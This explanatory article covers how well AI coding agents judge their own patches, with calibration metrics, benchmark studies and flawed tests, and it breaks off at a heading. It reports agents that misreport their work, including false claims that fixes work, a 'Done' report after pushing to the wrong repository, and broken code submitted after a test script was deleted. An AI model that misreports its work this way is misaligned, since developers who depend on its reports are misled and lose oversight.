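# How far AI agents can be trusted to judge their own technical proposals, and why people still filter them

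## What does it mean to trust an AI agent's judgement of its own work?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor, a code search and a test runner. Software developers now give agents whole jobs, such as finding out why a service keeps failing, repairing it and reporting back. The agent returns a proposal, which may be a patch (a set of changes to a program's code), a diagnosis, a design, a proof or a research idea. It usually also gives a verdict on the proposal, called a self-assessment, which is sometimes a percentage but often just a sentence saying that the problem is fixed. Trusting the self-assessment means letting it replace some of the checking that a person would otherwise do, for instance by merging a patch unread because the agent rated it highly, or by reading only the first of five diagnoses.

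An agent's assessment of its own work matters more when developers don't watch it closely. A developer who hands off a task and comes back later often has only the agent's report to rely on, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*.

### The judgements inside one debugging run

In one case from the real coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, a server kept raising errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the database and wrongly told the user that the tables would now exist before the background jobs queried them. The agent re-examined its set-up routine only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It found that the routine discarded every piece of SQL (the language of database commands) it received, because each one began with a comment.

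That claim was only the most visible judgement in the run. In a debugging run, the agent usually starts by reading the code and forming a view of what the code does. It compares this with the request and decides what is missing or broken. It then picks a fix and asserts that it will work. After editing, it runs a test or a script and decides what the result proves. Then it decides to stop, and writes a report. Every step except the edit itself involves a judgement about the agent's own understanding or work, and a mistake in any of them can remain uncorrected at the end of the run.

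*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 runs by four models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software tasks. The researchers used a language model to extract and judge every checkable claim about the task in the models' written reasoning, and checked samples by hand. The average run contained 191 claims, of which at least 9.6%, or about 18, were false. Claims about what the task required were false least often, at 5.5%, compared with 13.5% for claims about how the existing code behaved and 14.7% for claims that a certain mechanism would work. Most of these false claims do no harm. Of the runs that solved their task, 96.7% contained false claims, since the agent often recovers from the error or writes a patch that does not depend on it. The number of false claims in a run therefore doesn't show whether the patch works.

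Running tests does not settle whether an agent's work is correct, because the agent usually chooses the test and interprets the result. *EGSS* (2026) examined 500 runs. In 440 of them the agent tested its own patch before submitting it, and 157 of those patches were wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, with a mock client in place of the real services. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

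An agent's decision to stop working and submit is easy to overlook because it leaves little text. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) isolates this decision by cutting each record after the last test output and before the submission, then scoring what the agent does next. In one failure, an agent saw its script produce the expected warning, deleted the script and submitted broken code.

Yang and colleagues annotated 435 agent reports and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Some of those claims are minor, such as a wrong count of files. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to an agent, and 22.58% involved a misreport of the agent's own work. They could only count misreports that a developer noticed.

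### Four forms of self-assessment

Researchers and users ask agents for verdicts in several forms, and the forms support different decisions.

An agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts or once it can see the finished proposal. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, illustrate both with an error in an authentication service. The estimated chance of success was 72% before any code existed, 78% partway through the work and 92% once the patch was complete. An agent told to look for bugs estimated 85%, but the patch failed. In their experiments, the estimates come from separate instances of the model that wrote the patch, so "its own work" here means work by the same model in a different conversation.

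The early estimate can rest only on the task description and the state of the code, and it helps in deciding whether to delegate the task. The late estimate can also draw on the patch, and it helps in deciding whether to accept it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call these in-advance and after-the-fact confidence, and note that most earlier research dealt only with the second. More information ought to make the late estimate better, but that has to be tested, and the 92% above is a reason for caution.

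An agent can also judge its work by ranking several candidates. *STAR* (2026) deals with agents that diagnose failures in microservices, which are applications split into many small programs that call one another. Such an agent ends with a ranked list of possible root causes, each with a confidence score, and suggests small tests to verify them. Even if all the scores are far too high, an engineer can use the order to decide where to look first. But the engineer can't tell from the order whether the top candidate is right, or whether the true cause is on the list.

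The crudest form is a claim of completion, such as "fixed", "done" or "all tests pass", which amounts to giving a probability of 100% without stating the number. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The report was persuasive because the agent had really done all of this, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request that the user cared about had not changed.

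### How to score a self-assessment

Suppose an agent makes N proposals and gives proposal i a probability pᵢ of being correct. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if proposal i is correct and 0 otherwise. The base rate b is the average of the yᵢ.

A self-assessment has good calibration if claims at each level come true at that level:

Pr(y = 1 | p = q) = q, for every probability q that the agent uses.

Of the patches it rates at 80%, for example, 80% work. Overconfidence is a coarser quantity:

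overconfidence = (mean of pᵢ) − b

An agent can score zero here and still be badly calibrated, because excessive confidence in some proposals cancels excessive doubt about others. The expected calibration error, or ECE, stops gaps in different groups from cancelling. It sorts the proposals into bins of similar stated probability and averages the size of the gap in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

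In bin m there are nₘ proposals, accₘ is the share of them that are correct, and confₘ is their mean stated probability. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both measures. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true probability, so exaggerating in either direction does not help.

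None of this directly tests discrimination, the ability to give correct proposals higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of that is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = Pr(pᵢ > pⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0), with a tie counting as one half.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so guessing scores 0.5, and a score of 1 means every correct prediction has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

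### Ten patches, two reviewers

These measures can give completely different results. For example, suppose two reviewers assess ten patches, three of which are correct. Reviewer A gives every patch a 30% chance of being correct. Reviewer B gives the three correct patches 90% and the seven wrong ones 80%. The last row of the table shows an agent that declares all ten patches correct.

| Reviewer | Correct patches (3) | Wrong patches (7) | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
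|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.45 |
| "Fixed" every time | 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

A's ECE is zero because all its ratings fall in one bin, at 30%, and 30% of the patches in that bin are correct. B's ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. It would be 0.53 with wider bins that put 80% and 90% together, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the choice of bins can change which method looks best. There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair a correct patch with a wrong one. A rates both patches equally in every pair, which gives it a score of 0.5, while B always rates the correct patch higher and scores 1. A is much the better reviewer by ECE and Brier score, although it cannot tell a good patch from a bad one.

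Someone who knows how the ten patches turned out can easily repair B by rescaling its confidence p to 10p − 8, which turns 90% into 100% and 80% into 0%. Both ECE and Brier score then drop to zero. The AUROC stays at 1, because rescaling that preserves the order can't change it. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model whose confidence never exceeds one in a thousand but whose AUROC could still be perfect.

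Nothing of the kind works for A. Any rule that turns 30% into another number does so for all ten patches at once. The standard breakdown of the Brier score makes the difference exact:

Brier = reliability − resolution + b(1 − b)

The reliability term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed rates. Resolution measures how much actual success rates differ between proposals with different scores. The last term depends only on the base rate and is 0.21 here. A has zero reliability penalty and zero resolution. B has a reliability penalty of 0.451 and a resolution of 0.21, the most these ten patches allow. Rescaling the scores can remove the reliability penalty but cannot create resolution.

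Recalibration often helps less than hoped with real agents. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated scores to actual outcomes, to the after-the-fact estimates of GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC had been 0.58, barely above guessing, and rescaling the scores does not improve their order. The recalibrated estimates were therefore close to reviewer A's.

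B is the more useful reviewer for sorting proposals. A user with time to read three of the ten patches can read B's top three and find every correct one, whereas A's scores leave the choice arbitrary and yield 0.9 correct patches on average. Deciding whether to check a patch at all requires probabilities that match how often patches are correct. Suppose a bad patch that gets through loses the user four hours, and a review takes one hour and always catches it. On B's unrepaired figure of 80%, the expected loss from skipping the review is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 hours, so the user skips it seven times and is wrong each time. On A's figure, the expected loss is 2.8 hours, so the user checks everything, which is right for a batch in which most patches fail.

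However, A's advice is just the base rate, which a team can work out from its records of past patches without asking the agent. A self-assessment can improve on those records by discriminating between good and bad patches. Correcting B's numbers requires somebody to have already checked enough patches to learn what the numbers mean, and the correction holds only while the agent and the mix of tasks stay much the same.

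Whether to intervene in an agent's run also depends on how much the intervention would help, which can differ between two runs with the same probability of failure. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient.

### From one question to many steps

Kaddour and colleagues built on earlier research into a simpler question, whether a model can tell which questions it will answer correctly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks: trivia, filling in a missing word, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and short Python functions.

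They tested two quantities. P(True) is measured after the model has proposed an answer. The model is given the question again with that answer and the options "True" and "False", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". P(IK), "the probability that I know", is measured before the model answers. The team added an extra output to the model and trained it on 30 attempts at each question to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly.

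The results were encouraging for their time. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions not seen in training. P(IK) also rose when the model was given relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it was 18% without the relevant Wikipedia article and 78% with it.

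P(IK) transferred less well to new kinds of task. When trained on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of only 0.687 on Python functions, compared with 0.881 once the training included them. On arithmetic, it resembled a mild version of reviewer B. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was already 0.928, but its Brier score was a poor 0.194. Training on more kinds of task, including arithmetic, improved the Brier score to 0.042, while the AUROC rose only to 0.987. Models further trained on human feedback also looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment that flattened their probabilities largely fixed this on three different evaluations.

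Kadavath and colleagues found that models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes tend to be answers it already rates as plausible. They also compared two models on questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's P(IK) scores were only about six percentage points higher for the questions it could answer. Much of this apparent self-knowledge may reflect how hard the questions are in general.

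All these tasks end in a single answer, and even the Python functions are short. A debugging run ends in a state of a system, and it gets there through files the model has not yet read, tool outputs it cannot foresee and decisions it has not yet made. Kaddour and colleagues therefore replace P(IK) with P(IS), "the probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | the information available at that moment)

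The length of the run alone makes this harder to estimate. If each step fails with probability λ given that all earlier steps went well, and no later step can repair a failure, then a run of T steps succeeds with probability

R = (1 − λ)ᵀ

A run of 50 steps succeeds 61% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, but only 36% of the time if each has a 98% chance. Misjudging the success rate of a single step by one percentage point, an error too small to matter for a trivia question, therefore means misjudging the success rate of the whole run by about 25 points.

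Many runs succeed despite containing false claims, which shows that real agents do repair failures, so the formula underestimates the chances of an agent that notices its mistakes. Multiplying the agent's confidence at each step has a further flaw, which is that it ignores how the steps depend on one another. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a single coin flip decides whether each of two steps succeeds. An agent that states 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated at each, and the product is 25%. But the true chance that both steps succeed is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Lin and colleagues also measured this dependence for two models in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores through text commands. Successes tended to come together, and beyond the first few steps the product of the per-step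 success rates understated how often the agent was still on course.

It is also unclear what counts as success at a single step. An agent may read a file without error and still start on the wrong diagnosis because of it, which no one can see until later. Studies of agents mostly avoid this problem by asking about the end result. Barkan and colleagues let models work on 500 real software issues with up to 70 tool calls each, asked them after every call for the probability that they would eventually succeed, and scored the answers against whether the finished patch worked.

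## How well do coding agents predict whether their patches are correct?

Kaddour and colleagues studied this question using GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. A task consists of a code repository and a description of a change, and hidden tests determine whether the patch succeeds. The changes are fairly large, averaging 107 lines across 4.1 files, and a run could take about 15 minutes.

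Fresh copies of each model estimated the model's chance of success. They could read files, search the code and look through the version history, but they couldn't edit or run anything. The researchers worried that copies that tried out solutions would anchor on their own half-finished attempts, and didn't want them to see test results. Some copies saw only the task and the untouched repository, while others saw the record of a run that was 25%, 50% or 75% complete. Reviewers saw the finished patch, already applied to the code, and judged whether it solved the task. Half of the reviews used an ordinary prompt, and half used a prompt that told the reviewer to hunt for bugs.

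### Estimates and results

| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate before the work | After the work | After the work, hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every mean estimate is well above the success rate. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. Its estimates in ordinary reviews also clustered near 100%, but only about a fifth of the patches rated that highly passed.

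The agents erred mostly toward overconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. In ordinary reviews, the agents gave 72% of the failures an estimate of at least 70%, so a team that merged every patch rated at least 70% would have merged most of the bad ones. Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence in every model they tested.

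### Telling good patches from bad ones

The agents' scores barely ranked the good patches above the bad ones, unlike reviewer B's scores in the ten-patch example. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of estimate, with the 95% confidence intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report.

| Model | Before the work | After the work | Hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
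| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The intervals are wide because each model had only 22 to 35 successful patches to compare with its failures. For ordinary reviews, the data are consistent with both guessing and a modest ability to tell successful patches from failed ones.

All three models distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones slightly better before the work than after it, although the early copies had strictly less information. The abstract on the ICLR conference site says that early assessment "achieves better discrimination", but the longer version of the paper says only that it tends to, and that the differences are not always significant. The weaker wording is right. If the two kinds of estimate were equally good, the early one would still do better for all three models by luck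 one time in eight, and the three comparisons are not independent because they use the same tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, and the biggest risk identified was that the agent would have to know an exact setting name in Chromium, the browser engine, without being able to look it up. After the work, the reviewer listed what the patch added, found that the logic seemed sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The case illustrates the explanation well, but it is a single task the researchers selected, and the early estimate of 45% was not a firm prediction of failure.

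The pattern could also arise without any anchoring, because an AUROC computed over many different tasks mostly measures how well a predictor separates hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every run of the second a 90% risk, uses no information about individual runs, but its AUROC over all 20 is 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, since all ten runs have the same score.

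Kaddour and colleagues have one patch per model for each task, so they always compare patches for different tasks. A copy that sees only the task already has the information it needs to judge difficulty, and seeing the patch helps only if the copy can find what is wrong with it. But the early estimates are poor even as judgements of difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 using only fixed properties of the task, but its makers had trained it for this purpose and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 tasks.

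Knowing which tasks are hard helps a user decide what to delegate, but it doesn't help them choose between two patches for the same bug.

### Doubt in the middle of a run

Confidence fell as the runs went on. Between the 25% and 75% marks, GPT's mean estimate dropped from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67% and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. The estimate fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's.

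The agents doubted their work about as strongly in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, so this loss of confidence is a poor reason to stop a run. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run, although the size of the fall in its confidence had no significant relationship with the outcome.

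The calibration scores make these estimates look better than they are. GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) at the 75% mark was 0.19, lower than for any of its reviews of finished patches, but only because its mean estimate had fallen towards the success rate. With an AUROC of 0.53, the estimates were almost useless for separating successes from failures.

Repeated runs show the same weakness more directly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, and found that monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. The monitors were more accurate later in the run and for weaker agents. In simulations with a fixed budget, stopping runs early began to help only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

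### Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs

An ordinary review prompt shows the patch and asks for the probability that it is correct. The bug-hunting prompt of Kaddour and colleagues instructs the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps. The reviewer explores the surrounding code and reports any flaws before giving a probability. This took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for the ordinary prompt, and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

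One task required OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, to return a particular identifier with its search results. The patch added one line to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer noticed that this matched how the code treated similar identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further and found that the function that builds the output would still omit the field. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. This is better evidence of real insight than the qutebrowser case, because the reviewer identified a specific defect in the code.

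Over the whole sample, bug-hunting lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches that scored at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. But when most patches fail, any change that lowers a reviewer's scores will improve these figures, even if it lowers them equally for good and bad patches.

Kaddour and colleagues tested for this by measuring how far the bug-hunting prompt lowered scores for patches that passed and for patches that failed. GPT's scores fell by 11 points on passing patches and 12 on failing ones, so the prompt lowered both by about the same amount. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews did far better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01, against 0.30 for bug-hunting. Unlike Platt scaling, though, the prompt works without any past results.

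The prompt may have added information for the other two models. Gemini's scores fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64. With p-values of 0.18 and 0.09, neither difference is firm evidence on its own.

With the bug-hunting prompt, the three models also agreed less often, but their agreements were more often correct. The researchers counted any estimate over 50% as a prediction of success. When the models made their estimates before the work, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those agreements were correct. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Agreement between several models was therefore a poor reason to trust a patch under either prompt.

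### Comparison with the base rate

A reviewer who always states the base rate b, as reviewer A did, gets a Brier score of b(1 − b). For GPT, that is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The table compares this score with the agents' actual scores.

| Model | Always stating the base rate | Before the work | After the work | Hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
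| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Lower scores are better, so the constant forecast beats the agents in every case. That forecast uses the base rate, which nobody knew until the tests had run. But always saying 50% requires no knowledge and scores 0.25, which also beats every agent's score. Kaddour and colleagues tried combining the early and late estimates by taking the average, the lower one or the higher one, but the best result was 0.30, still worse than 0.25.

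A method that reads the agent's work can beat the base rate. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's written output whether its next piece of code would run without errors. The model's Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.129 for a constant forecast of the base rate. The agent's own stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.59, little better than Kaddour's reviews achieved on patches, even though predicting whether code will run is easier than predicting whether a whole patch is correct.

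### Fresh copies that could only read

In these results, the reviewers saw the patch in a new conversation. Developers more often ask the agent that has just written the patch, and its judgment may be less accurate. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues in a single action and then rate their correctness. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model saw its patch in a new conversation, as if it came from a user, 0.92 when it rated the patch in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The 0.99 is so far above the scores reported by Kaddour and colleagues that the choice of tasks must account for much of the difference. The direction of the effect still suggests that testing models in a new conversation overstates how well they judge patches they have just written.

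Another experiment found little difference between the two arrangements, and much better sorting in both. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on about 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 when the model stated its confidence right after producing the patch, and between 0.74 and 0.83 when a second, independent call to the same model judged the work. Calibration in the first arrangement varied widely, with an ECE of 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

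So coding models are not always poor at sorting correct patches from incorrect ones. The two studies used different models and tasks, and in Zhang's experiment the model produced the patch in a single call rather than a long run. Difficulty could again explain part of the higher AUROC. Zhang and colleagues checked this across all nine of their benchmarks by comparing only questions that the other three models had solved equally often. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of roughly 0.74, which suggests that it contained some information about the models' particular answers.

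The ban on running code is a more serious limitation of Kaddour's results. Agents usually test their patches, and a reviewer with a test runner might have caught some of the failures that looked correct when read. But the copies that judged unfinished runs could see the agent's record, including tool outputs, and overall they were no better at separating successes from failures. A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either, because in a small check with 25 patches they also overrated patches from other models.

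### Failures that were not failures

All of this assumes that the hidden tests are right. Developers wrote them as part of the original fix, to check that particular fix, so a different one can solve the reported problem and still fail the tests.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework, in which a date field crashed when a user entered a huge number. The only stated requirement is that the field not crash, but the test passes only if the code returns exactly the text "0-0-0". An agent that stops the crash in another sensible way and says it is 90% sure of its fix is scored as overconfident, even though it has judged its work well.

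OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified for such faults in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required specific implementation details. One test imports a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a valid patch without that name fails before the test checks anything. Other tests checked for functions that the description left out.

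OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of these, its reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter that the tests required. Such memorization matters for calibration as well as success rates. A model has good reason to be confident in a fix it has memorized, and the patch then passes, so confidence and success may be more strongly correlated on this benchmark than on a company's private code. This could partly explain the better sorting that Zhang and colleagues found.

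OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents and a researcher then checked the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized these results as about 30%.

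### How much overconfidence survives

Suppose that 30 of Kaddour's 100 tasks were broken, and that every model's patches for those 30 were correct but marked as failures. Correcting this would raise each success rate by 30 points. The table shows how that would change the gap between the models' estimates after the work and their results. It also includes a less extreme case, in which 61% of the patches on broken tasks were wrongly failed.

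| Assumption | GPT-5.2-Codex: success, gap | Gemini 3 Pro: success, gap | Claude Opus 4.5: success, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests were right | 35%, 38 points | 22%, 55 points | 27%, 34 points |
| 61% of patches on broken tasks were correct failures of the test, not the patch | 53%, 20 points | 40%, 37 points | 45%, 16 points |
| All patches on broken tasks were correct | 65%, 8 points | 52%, 25 points | 57%, 4 points |

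In the most generous case, about a fifth of GPT's gap remains, just under half of Gemini's and an eighth of Claude's. A success rate measured on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the remaining gap could be zero for GPT and Claude but not for Gemini.

The generous case almost certainly goes too far. OpenAI notes that leading models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken, at least a third of the broken ones must be among those passes. Some tasks count as broken because their tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes through. OpenAI's automated review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and its engineers found the same in 9.4%.

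The 61% figure comes from Aggarwal and Hu, who used two language models to flag tasks whose tests require more than the description states. They flagged 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 23% of SWE-bench Verified. They then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests passed. This figure is probably too high as well, since loosened tests can also admit bad patches. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that seemed fair, 29% of the failed patches passed. Applying a rate from one benchmark to another is also imprecise, but it puts the remaining gap at around half for GPT and Claude and two-thirds for Gemini.

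The comparison with the base rate is sturdier. When a failure becomes a success, the squared error for that patch changes from p² to (1 − p)², a difference of 1 − 2p. If 30 failures out of 100 become successes, the Brier score becomes

new Brier = old Brier + 0.3 × (1 − 2p̄)

where p̄ is the mean estimate for those 30 patches. If the reviewers rated them about as highly as the rest, the scores for ordinary reviews become 0.26 for GPT, 0.49 for Gemini and 0.29 for Claude. Always stating the new base rate would score 0.23, 0.25 and 0.25. The reviews still lose even in the most generous case, though GPT and Claude come fairly close.

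Wrong grades also hide some of a reviewer's ability to sort, because they put good patches on both sides of the comparison. If m is the share of graded failures that were really correct, and the reviewer scored them like other correct patches, then

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − m)

For GPT, m is at most 30/65, and at that limit the AUROC of its ordinary reviews rises from 0.58 to 0.65. Gemini's rises from 0.51 to 0.52 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.58. Broken tests could therefore explain much of the overconfidence, but they can't explain why the scores were so poor at separating correct patches from incorrect ones. The small sample could have lowered the measured AUROCs by more than broken tests could.

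Grading errors in the agents' favour would widen the gap further. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. It also reports that a leading model copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved, and that the model still solved only 237 of those once access was blocked. If any passes in Kaddour's sample came from weak tests or copied fixes, the true success rates were lower than reported.

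Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks and tightened the grading of the rest. Repeating the calibration experiment on the cleaned benchmark would still be difficult, because Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of its 642 tasks, which leaves about four failures for a reviewer to find. In the hardest subset of 51 tasks, Opus 5 fails one, while Haiku 5.5, the weakest system they tested, fails 24.

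## Do newer models, more progress on a task or past failures make self-assessment better?

A model that solves 99.4% of its tasks, as Claude Opus 5 does on the cleaned benchmark, can't be overconfident by more than 0.6 percentage points, even if it declares every task solved. Its self-assessments can therefore look almost perfect without distinguishing the tasks it solved from those it failed. When a newer model is less overconfident, either its estimates have improved or its success rate has risen closer to them.

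So far, the second explanation accounts for most of the change. Stronger models also seem to judge finished work somewhat better, but the evidence for that comes from a different kind of experiment, in which every model judges the same attempts.

### What a rising success rate does by itself

If an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on every task, its overconfidence is 0.8 − b, where b is its actual success rate. Each percentage point of extra success therefore reduces its overconfidence by one point. Its Brier score is (0.8 − b)² + b(1 − b).

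| Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Always stating the base rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 points | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 30 points | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 10 points | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 95% | −15 points | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The agent's ability to judge itself does not improve between the first row and the last. Its Brier score keeps improving even after the agent becomes underconfident, because outcomes that are nearly always the same are easy to predict.

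Real models come fairly close to this. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with a much larger one, GLM-5.2, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then made 32 attempts at the task. The table shows the results on TBLite, a set of 100 such tasks. The mean estimate is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

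| Model | Actual success | Overconfidence | Mean estimate | Brier score | Always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% | 0.21 | 0.20 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three models, even though it gave the highest estimates. Its estimates were about six points higher than Qwen's, but its success rate was 31 points higher. Tmax-9B is a cleaner comparison because it is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. That training reduced overconfidence by 16 points, 13 from a higher success rate and 3 from lower estimates. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks, the reduction was 17 points, 10 from a higher success rate and 7 from lower estimates. So the training did improve the estimates, but by less than it reduced overconfidence.

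One task on the harder set involved token authentication for a web connection. Qwen and GLM each estimated an 88% chance of completing it. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, so its estimate looks well calibrated, but Qwen failed all 32.

All three models' estimates fell on the harder benchmark, by nearly as much as their success rates did. Qwen's mean estimate fell by 17 points and its success rate by 20. The estimates apparently reflected task difficulty much better than the models' own weakness, which fits the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that P(IK) may largely track how hard a question is for models in general.

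### Better judgement of finished work

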